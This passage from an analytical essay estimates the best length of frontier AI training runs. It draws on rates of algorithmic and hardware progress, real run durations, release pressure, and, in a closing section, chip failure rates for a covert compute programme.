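Training data is probably the easiest thing to replace. Developers now often end the main phase of training with a stage called mid-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes three common changes in this stage: a better mixture of data, a lower learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and longer input texts. Mid-training for the open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) used about 1.9 trillion tokens, extended the maximum input from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and brought in more long documents, worked reasoning and records of agents completing tasks.

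Those changes were planned, but developers can also improvise. Marin started training a model with 8 billion weights without a settled recipe, and changed its finishing date, its chips and most of its data over five unplanned phases. When one dataset began to run out after 3.8 trillion tokens, Marin lowered the learning rate to finish the model. It then found that it had more time, so it raised the learning rate again over 2,000 steps, switched to another dataset and trained on roughly eight trillion more tokens. The error jumped briefly, then settled slightly below its level before the first attempt to finish. The last phase included datasets released since that attempt.

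Changing the data late in a run can have a large effect. Marin finished its 32-billion-weight model twice from the same checkpoint, so only the last sixth of training differed. The second version used a better shuffling method, cleaner mathematical data and some extra educational code. Its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 29 to 43, and its average over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2. But better data can be hard to recognise. In short trials for the smaller model, adding supposedly high-quality text made the model worse at general tasks until Marin mixed in a collection of example questions and answers.

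Small changes to the network itself are also possible during a run. Marin's 32-billion-weight run became unstable after about 70,000 steps. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) lists several failed remedies, including limits on the size of updates and a switch to Muon, a newer optimiser. Marin had no time to tune Muon, which weakens the evidence from its failure. Marin then went back to the checkpoint at step 80,000 and added a normalisation step to the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. The error rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, under 0.2% of the total, and the instability disappeared.

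Replacing the attention mechanism takes more training. Standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts, while sparse attention selects only some of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek converted an existing model to sparse attention in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), though strictly the result was a new model built on an earlier one. It trained the new selection component on 2.1 billion tokens and then the whole model on another 944 billion, and performance stayed about the same. DeepSeek later planned the switch in advance. The smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained with standard attention for its first trillion tokens and with sparse attention for most of the remaining 31 trillion. In a much smaller test in *HiSA* (2026), a converted model with 135 million weights matched an unconverted copy after equal further training.

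Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly compared early and late adoption in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. They trained two models, each with 109 billion weights, on 3 trillion tokens each. One used sparse attention throughout, and the other switched to it after 2.6 trillion tokens. The first model scored higher on 24 of 30 benchmarks, the second on five, and they tied on one. Many of the gaps were small, but on HumanEval the scores were 64 and 58. The late switch still brought the main benefit of sparse attention, which is that processing long texts takes less compute. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since each approach was run only once, but the pattern suggests that late adopters get most, but not all, of the gain.

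Deeper changes are less reliable. Developers can turn an ordinary network into a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of its weights for each token, or shrink a trained model by removing weights. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) notes that recovering a model's abilities after such conversions has generally taken substantial further training, and that performance on long texts sometimes does not recover.

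### How much of progress is adoptable

The value of f depends on which of these changes account for most algorithmic progress, which researchers disagree about. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of it to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. A run already under way could hardly have switched to the transformer, and could have corrected the balance only in part, because changing the number of weights is difficult. Most of the other innovations tested had small effects. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the paper, puts them at less than a tenth of the total improvement, extrapolated to 2025. On this evidence, f would be close to zero.

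Other researchers attribute most progress to better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* concludes this for the period since 2019, based on fairly small-scale experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers it plausible that data quality explains most gains, though it stresses how uncertain all such estimates are. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that better data matters far more than most changes to the network. The main exceptions it names are mid-training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Both come after the main phase of training, so a run could adopt them even if they were invented after it began. If this view is right, f is well above one half.

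The two views conflict less than they seem, because changes as large as the transformer are rare. In most years a run could adopt much of what is new, but occasionally a new design would make the run obsolete, and continuing it would be a mistake however good its data was. A reasonable guess for f is between a quarter and three quarters, which gives a best length of 9.5 to 13 months with a fixed budget.

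## Measurements of how fast chips and algorithms improve

In 2025, Epoch AI updated the two rates behind the best run length to threefold a year for algorithms (range twofold to sixfold) and 1.35-fold a year for hardware price-performance (range 1.25 to 1.47). With the continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30, the formula from the basic model gives

L = 1/(1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI carried the uncertainty in both rates through the formula and got a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Combining the fast ends of the two published ranges gives 5.5 months, and the slow ends give 13.1. The published upper limit of 14.2 months is therefore slightly too long, perhaps because Epoch AI rounded the slowest algorithmic rate to "twofold".

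The 2022 version of the model put the longest worthwhile run at about 15 months. The estimate has fallen since then, almost entirely because the rate of algorithmic improvement rose from 0.541 to 1.10. Changing only the chip rate would have shortened the run from 14.6 months to 14.3, while changing only the algorithmic rate would have shortened it to 8.7.

The old rate came from retraining image classifiers and the new one from language models, measured in a different way, so the difference does not mean that algorithms began to improve twice as fast. The method may explain more of the difference than the subject does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists another estimate for image classification, by Erdil and Besiroglu, who found that the compute needed halves every nine months, a rate of 0.92. If Sevilla and colleagues had used that rate in 2022,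 they would have got a best length of ten months.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new systems to the same standard and count the FLOP each needs, as Hernandez and Brown did. That is very expensive for large language models, so most later estimates are inferred from models already released.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data:

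error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from data. One of them, E, is the error that would remain however large the model became. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more weights and more data than it has. They replaced N with N e^(nt) and D with D e^(mt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate n + m.

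They fitted about 90 variants of this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text, and chose one that gave good predictions for models left out of the fit. It implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year.

The equation assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had the same algorithms and data. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, called this assumption "clearly false" and cited an argument that the true rate of improvement might be up to nine times slower. At that rate, the best run length would be more than two years. Updated data also widened the confidence interval for the rate to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold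 a year, which gives best run lengths from 17 months down to less than three months.

A simpler method is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, gives central estimates of a tenfold fall a year by this method and a sixfold fall by a statistical one.

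Few models set each record, so a single pair can distort the measured rate of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

Tracking records also counts some gains that only developers who are behind can use. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. A follower can wait for someone else to release a better model and then distil it, but the leader has no better model to distil. Scher's rates imply a best run length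 of three or four months, which might be right for a follower but is probably too short for a developer at the frontier.

### What "three times a year" covers

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post, Byrnes argues that three well-known estimates agree only by coincidence. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that progress is now about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold in a 2025 study of prices.

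The price study measured how quickly it became cheaper to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by running openly available models. Tadepalli reports that, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the cost fell 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. This rate applies to the cost of using a finished model, which Byrnes thinks has fallen mainly because of distillation. Cheaper use is little reason to delay training. The main exception is reinforcement learning, where the model has to run during training to produce much of its own training material.

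Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware progress twice. Suppose a company trains at 60% utilisation, then buys more chips, and utilisation drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%. They may count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, but the company has only recovered the speed it paid for when it bought the chips. The run-length model already includes that gain in hardware progress, so adding it to g_S as well would make the best run look too short.

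Byrnes's own estimate is much lower. Setting aside the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This excludes gains from better data, the ability to handle longer texts and engineering for particular hardware. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and wrote the post quickly, so these figures are rough.

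As a check, Byrnes uses a newer version of Karpathy's comparison with GPT-2. Karpathy puts the original cost at about $43,000 and the cost of matching it seven years later at $73, a fall of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that this could be made up of:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from engineering for particular hardware
- 8-fold from better data

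The split is a guess, but the run-length model uses only the total. A 600-fold fall in seven years is a combined rate of 0.91 per year, which gives a best run length of 13 months. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured this effect by training transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ FLOP and, as Epoch AI reports, 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the smaller scale, all the innovations tested in the paper together gave only about an eightfold gain.

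Extrapolating these results to the size of frontier models in 2023 gives a total gain of 6,930-fold since 2012, or 2.23-fold a year. Tadepalli calculates that only about 2.6-fold of the total is independent of scale, a rate of 0.09 a year. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP and the frontier models used about 10²³.

Scale matters for run length because the only algorithmic gains a developer gets by waiting come from new methods. Byrnes imagines that the whole field adopts the transformer in 2018, then changes only the amount of compute until 2025. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so an estimate like that of Ho and colleagues would show steady algorithmic progress throughout. But a developer who waited from 2018 to 2025 would still have the same algorithm.

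Gains from scaling up an existing method do not belong in g_S, even if the method works better at large scale. If the method stays the same, the start date that gives the most FLOP also gives the best model, however steeply capability rises with compute.

If scale-independent improvements were the only reason to wait besides better chips, the best run would last 1/(0.30 + 0.09) years, or 31 months. Byrnes's figure of 30% a year for these improvements gives 21 months. Both estimates are probably too long for a frontier developer because they leave out large inventions and better data. Someone who started a long run just before the transformer appeared would have lost far more than 9% a year. Developers also spend heavily on data. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from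 large AI developers.

Data improvements can also make progress look faster than it is, because developers choose data that helps with the skills people test. The same essay suggests that Llama 2, a 2023 model, probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the much newer Qwen3. Few developers would mind losing that knowledge, but some of the measured gain therefore comes from training for a narrower purpose.

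### Recent estimates and what they imply

Two estimates from 2026 try to account for all this evidence. Tadepalli combines the price study, the estimate by Ho and colleagues, the scale-independent rate and the image-classifier estimate into a rate of 0.92 (range 0.42 to 2.02), or 2.5-fold a year. With chips improving at 0.30, that gives a best run length of 9.8 months (range 5.2 to 16.7). Tadepalli was mainly interested in the cost of running AI researchers, and so gave priority to the efficiency of finished models.

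Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, including improvements in post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This implies a best length of 4.6 months, with a range of 2.8 to 12.1 months. In a simpler comparison, Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models suggests progress of twofold to fivefold a year, or best lengths of 12 to 6 months.

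The table shows how the result changes with the algorithmic rate. Chips improve 1.35-fold a year in every column except the fourth. The third column uses the formula for upgrading methods during a run, and the last column shows how much a developer would get by planning for threefold progress and training for 8.6 months.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Best length, method fixed at the start | Best length if a run can adopt half of new gains | Best length if chips stop improving, method fixed | Share of maximum from an 8.6-month run, method fixed |
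|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17.0 months | 20.0 months | 29.6 months | 83% |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months | 10.9 months | 10.9 months | 100% |
| 6-fold | 5.7 months | 7.5 months | 6.7 months | 91% |
| 10-fold | 4.6 months | 6.1 months | 5.2 months | 79% |

The best length varies almost fourfold in the second column, but an 8.6-month run always gets at least 79% of the maximum. How fast algorithms improve matters far more for long runs. With a fixed method, a two-year run gets 94% of the maximum if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, 46% if threefold and 8% if tenfold.

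### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these estimates rely on past models, and progress may have sped up since. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

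METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

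If the speed-up applies only to algorithms, doubling the algorithmic rate in the formula from 1.10 to 2.20 shortens the best run from 8.6 months to 4.8. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which would give a best run of 5.5 months. The 1.4-fold figure gives 6.5 months.

The effect could be larger. METR's main estimate comes from an index of capabilities, which rises when methods improve and when developers use more compute. If total progress doubled while compute grew no faster than before, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. For example, suppose compute grows at 1.31 a year, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022, and the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Total progress then goes from 2.41 to 4.82, of which algorithms contribute 3.51.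 The best run would last only about three months.

However, much of the recent progress may come from reinforcement learning, which developers can add late in a run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. With the algorithmic rate doubled to 2.20, the best run length is 4.8 months if developers can add none of the new gains to a run, 6.3 months if they can add half, and 11.6 months if they can add all.

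If progress keeps accelerating, the basic formula should use the rate on the day the run starts, so each later run should be shorter than the one before. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If algorithms then improved a hundredfold a year, the best run with a fixed method would last 2.4 months.

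It is unclear whether the acceleration will continue that far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month, but more use does not guarantee proportionally more progress. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

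Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if that figure is at least 2, so the estimate is just high enough. Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but they leave out the compute needed for experiments, which probably makes continued acceleration look easier than it is.

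### When chips get more expensive

Hardware progress is easier to measure than algorithmic progress, but it is uneven. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year before mid-2024, then doubled yearly. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the best length for a training run is 10.4 months at the earlier hardware rate and 6.7 months at the later one.

Shortages could slow the trend again or reverse it. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the cost of renting older chips had risen that autumn. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that compute prices may be rising, which would happen if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. A memory shortage would push prices up further, because every AI chip needs a large amount of fast memory.

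If price-performance stops improving, the best run lengthens from 8.6 months to 10.9. If the price of computing power rises by 20% a year, the best run lengthens to 13.1 months, because a developer who waits gets better methods but fewer chips.

The formula does not depend on today's price, so price affects the best length only through expected changes. High prices today are a reason to wait if the developer expects the shortage to end. If prices will fall by 20% over the next year on top of the usual improvement, the best run lasts 7.4 months.

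Spending on compute is also growing, by fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's November list. If training budgets grow at these rates, and developers can add chips but not new methods during a run, DeLorenzo's equation gives a best run length of 6.2 months for fourfold growth and 6.6 months for threefold, using the 2025 rates of improvement for chips and algorithms.

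Faster research and more expensive chips have opposite effects on the best length for a training run, but faster research has the larger effect. If the rate of algorithmic progress has doubled and chips have stopped improving, the best run with a fixed budget and method lasts 5.5 months.

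## How long real training runs have lasted

Frontier language models have recently trained for about three months, roughly a third of the 8.6 months that Epoch AI's figures for rates of progress imply is best. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5).

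If that trend continued, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The 90% interval is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029, because both the trend and the limit are uncertain. Epoch AI's draft analysis *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a one-year limit, which gives a central estimate of March 2029. A three-year limit moves the date to 2031.

Training time has grown more slowly in a broader sample. Emberson (2024), in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, found that it had grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010 among notable models of all kinds, including image classifiers and game-playing systems but excluding fine-tuned models. The table shows some of the runs on Epoch AI's list.

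| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
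| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

The largest runs stopped getting longer in 2023. Six models on the list used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and all six trained for between 89 and 104 days, although the biggest used 32 times as much compute as the smallest. If training time had grown 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4's 95 days, a comparable run ending in early 2025 would have taken about 180 days, but Grok 3 took 90. The 1.4-fold trend therefore seems to mainly reflect growth from 2020 to 2023, although six models is a small sample and round figures such as 90 and 100 days are probably approximate.

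This makes May 2027 look too early. If training runs grew 1.4-fold a year from Grok 3's 90 days, they would reach 8.6 months in spring 2028. At 1.2-fold a year, they would not reach that length until around the end of 2030.

The longest language-model runs came from developers with less computing power. Falcon-180B trained for twice as long as Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute. Amazon's AlexaTM (120 days) and the open BLOOM project (117 days) used even less. The basic model does not explain this pattern, because its best run length does not depend on the budget. The simplest explanation is that developers who cannot get more chips train for longer instead. The pattern is loose, though, since Meta trained OPT-175B, which is about as large as BLOOM, in 33 days.

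Only two runs on the list exceeded 8.6 months, and neither produced a language model. DreamerV3, a system that learns to play games, took 272 days but averaged less than ten trillion FLOP per second, which a single V100 chip could supply. OpenAI Five took 296 days, but it is weak evidence against the limit because OpenAI kept changing the system's design during the run.

### A test of the model's assumptions

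In spring 2023, students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, with mentors at Epoch AI, compared the model with past runs in *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*. They combined several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 runs but could use only 95, mostly because the training time of the others was unknown. For those 95, they recalculated compute from training time, assuming 30% utilisation, and cost from the full purchase price of the chips.

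They first checked whether any run had exceeded the limits from the 2022 model. They used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, which lowered the limit to 10 months when accounting for chips and algorithms, and to 5.4 months when also accounting for budgets. The longest run in their data lasted six months, so it exceeded only the 5.4-month limit. Epoch AI now lists OpenAI Five at 296 days, which would also exceed the 9.1-month limit for chips and budgets.

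Many other theories would also predict runs shorter than ten months, so the students tested the reasoning behind the limits too. If developers time their runs to take advantage of better chips, they should be using recent ones. But the average run used a chip that had been on the market for two and a half years and offered about half as much computation per dollar as the best available. Among runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average chip was three years old. The model also implies that, in any year, longer runs should use less cost-effective chips, because developers had to buy them earlier. The students found this relationship only in 2016, for which they had four runs.

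A third test is less convincing. The students found that longer runs got far more FLOP per dollar, which they took as a sign that developers could have gained by training longer. But FLOP per dollar is the chip's price-performance multiplied by the length of the run. Run lengths in the data vary by several orders of magnitude and price-performance varies much less, so a strong correlation between run length and FLOP per dollar is almost guaranteed. The model also predicts this correlation for runs well below the limit.

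The use of old chips is a more serious problem for the model. It suggests that many developers train on whatever hardware they already have, so waiting a few months would give them better methods but not better chips. The limit would then be 10.9 months, still under a year, but chip progress would have little effect on it.

The students also emailed researchers to ask how they chose run lengths. Many did not reply, and many others said they could not discuss it. Members of the EleutherAI community said that progress in hardware and software was too unpredictable to plan around, and that an unexpected new method could lengthen a run if the developer switched to it.

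The students were more than 95% confident that the model does not describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that it will not in the future. They still considered most of its limits plausible. Their own ceiling for runs before 2030 was roughly six months, based on the longest run in their data and the trend in each year's longest run, which reaches 6.6 months in 2030.

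The study took only about 50 hours, and its data end before most of today's frontier developers had trained their largest models. Even its "large" runs start at 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/3,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3. Its price tests leave out every run on Google's TPUs, because developers rent those chips and they have no purchase price. The study is good evidence that researchers did not plan around future chips, but weak evidence about the companies that now spend billions on hardware.

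In a later reply to the study, Jaime Sevilla still considered the argument coherent and expected a ceiling of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. Sevilla thought that in practice developers mostly weigh what further training would add against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying a release. Sevilla thereby conceded the students' main point about how developers decide without conceding the ceiling, because the competitive version of the argument requires only that developers who train for too long fall behind.

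### The cost of a late release

Release pressure could explain why the largest runs have stayed at about three months. A developer who extends a 90-day run by six weeks gets 47% more compute from the same chips. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, that would raise a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro to about 53%. But the developer gives up six weeks of sales and publicity, and a rival may release a model first.

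In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the run-length model, by contrast, adding six weeks to a run of the best length reduces effective compute at the deadline by only 1%.

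The formula can include release pressure as an extra rate. Suppose that delay costs a developer as much as losing effective compute at a continuous yearly rate r, on top of the progress that rivals make at rate g. The developer then chooses L to maximise L e^(−(g + r)L), which gives

L = 1/(g + r)

With g at 1.40, 90 days is the best length for a run if r is about 2.7, which means that each month of delay is as bad as losing a fifth of the model's effective compute. That seems plausible for a company with close rivals, but nobody has measured r, and any run length shorter than 1/g would be the best choice for some value of r.

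Stopping early also loses fairly little effective compute. Under the formula for badly timed runs, a 90-day run gets about two thirds of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day. Even weak commercial reasons could outweigh a loss of that size.

Other uses of a company's chips could have the same effect, because a longer run would occupy chips that researchers want for the next model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose accounts became public when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. All three spent most of their research compute on experiments and other work before the final run.

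These explanations make the nine-month limit hard to test. Three-month runs fit this limit, but they fit a two-year limit or no limit equally well. Stronger evidence would be run lengths growing more slowly as they approached nine months, or a developer losing its lead because it trained for much longer. Neither has happened at the frontier, because something else stopped runs from lengthening before they got that far.

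### What counts as one run

Published run lengths may also measure different things. Developers usually follow pretraining with several further stages, and a reported length may or may not include them. The small language model in *EngGPT2* (2026) is one of the newest with a public length for each stage:

| Stage | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23 days | 235,000 |
| Training on long texts | 20 hours | 2,000 |
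| Mid-training | 7 days | 12,000 |
| Fine-tuning and alignment | about 10 days | 4,000 |

Pretraining accounted for 93% of the chip-hours but only 56% of the time. The run lasted 23 days counting only pretraining, or about 41 days counting every stage, assuming no gaps between them. Including the later stages hardly changes an estimate of total FLOP, but it makes the run almost 80% longer.

The gap may be larger for frontier models, which now receive far more reinforcement learning. xAI finished pretraining a model with 1.5 trillion weights in May 2026 and then began fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). The model is thought to be the base of Grok 4.5, which was available by mid-July, so the later stages could have taken up to about two months.

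Training runs are also harder to time when they build on earlier models. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reported that the software company Cognition had announced SWE-2.1, a programming model it made by applying reinforcement learning to an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cognition's training might have been short, but the model also depends on all of Moonshot's pretraining. Emberson's trend avoids this problem by excluding fine-tuned models, but that leaves out a common way of making new models.

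The right definition of a training run depends on the question. The 8.6-month limit for a fixed method suits pretraining. If the run also covers mid-training and reinforcement learning, where methods are easier to change, the relevant limit is between 8.6 and 17 months. Comparing the length of a whole project with the 8.6-month limit would make developers seem closer to their limit than they are.

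Outsiders often cannot tell when a run begins or ends. Only 19 of the 42 frontier models in Epoch AI's draft analysis had estimates of both compute and training time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared Anthropic's announcement. One reader asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one generation and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway, and no public information settles the question.

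### Whether runs are still getting longer

The little evidence from 2026 does not suggest that pretraining has lengthened. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and lists longer training among the causes, but it gives no newer figure for run length. The most relevant recent figure is second-hand. The blogger alby13 (2026) reports Elon Musk as saying that pretraining xAI's largest planned model, with 10 trillion weights, would take about two months. The 1.4-fold trend would put frontier runs at more than six months by mid-2026. Musk's figure covered only pretraining, and the real run may have taken longer, but the figure would have to be too low by a factor of three to match the trend.

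Developers may also have less reason to lengthen pretraining than they did in 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, disappointed many people when it was released in 2025. Each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times as large as the last, but OpenAI broke that pattern with GPT-5. If companies gain more from reinforcement learning than from additional pretraining, the total time spent on a model could keep rising while pretraining stays at two or three months.

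If training runs permanently stopped getting longer, training compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster. Without the factor of 1.4 a year from longer runs, growth would fall from fivefold a year to 3.6-fold. Compute would double every six and a half months instead of every five, and after three years the largest run would be about 2.7 times smaller than on the old trend. Epoch AI's draft analysis tests this more directly by calculating how much compute each frontier model's hardware could have supplied in exactly one year. This one-year capacity grew 3.2-fold a year, while the compute developers used grew 4.8-fold.

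These figures imply that longer runs contributed between a fifth and a quarter of the growth since 2020, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's estimate of a third covers the period since 2018.

So far, developers have made up the difference with more and faster chips. Less than two years after GPT-4, Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute in a slightly shorter run, which is growth of 4.3-fold a year with no contribution from training time. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, according to Epoch AI, while xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster it built with more than 100,000 H100s, each about three times as fast.

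At least one more step of this kind is possible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's newer site, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. A 90-day run on the whole site at 40% utilisation would use about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 13 times as much as Grok 3. In April 2026, though, xAI was using the site to train seven models at once.

Later steps will be harder. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and releasing a model. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes around six months, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Replacing three years of lost growth in run length would require 2.7 times as many chips, which would add about five months of preparation by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies could instead give training a larger share of the chips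 they already have. Final runs take less than half of research compute at the three developers Epoch AI studied, so giving them all of it could at least double their size. That would replace about two years of lengthening but leave no chips for experiments.

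## Records of chip failure and the loss of a stock that cannot be replaced

A company can replace failed chips by buying more, but a covert programme might not be able to, because every purchase would risk discovery under an agreement that monitored chip production and sales. Without replacements, its stock would shrink at the attrition rate d, which counts only permanent failures. If d is 0.05, about 5% of the surviving chips fail each year.

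Published records rarely measure d directly for modern AI chips. The closest evidence comes from logs of interrupted training runs and the maintenance history of older supercomputers.

### From interruptions to dead chips

The best-known log is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its model with 405 billion weights. During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected. It attributed 148 of these to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory, a total of 220, or just over half. (The report gives the 148 as 30.1% of the unexpected interruptions, but it is 35%. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake.)

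The cluster ran for 16,384 × 54/365, or about 2,420, chip-years. Dividing 220 by this gives 0.09 interruptions per chip-year. If each one had destroyed a different chip, d would be 0.09.

Many of Meta's 220 failures probably destroyed nothing. When an H100 finds a memory error it cannot correct, it can often stop only the affected program and block off the bad part of the memory. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a Korean training cluster, lists the remedy for each common error code. A contained memory error needs only a restart of the program, a fault in the links between chips needs a reset, and a chip that the server can no longer detect needs a reboot. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. It also cites a study of 256 chips, where restarting could fix 73%.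 Both figures include software failures, so neither gives the share of Meta's 220 that left a working chip.

One bad chip can also cause several interruptions. In a later Meta run, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers.

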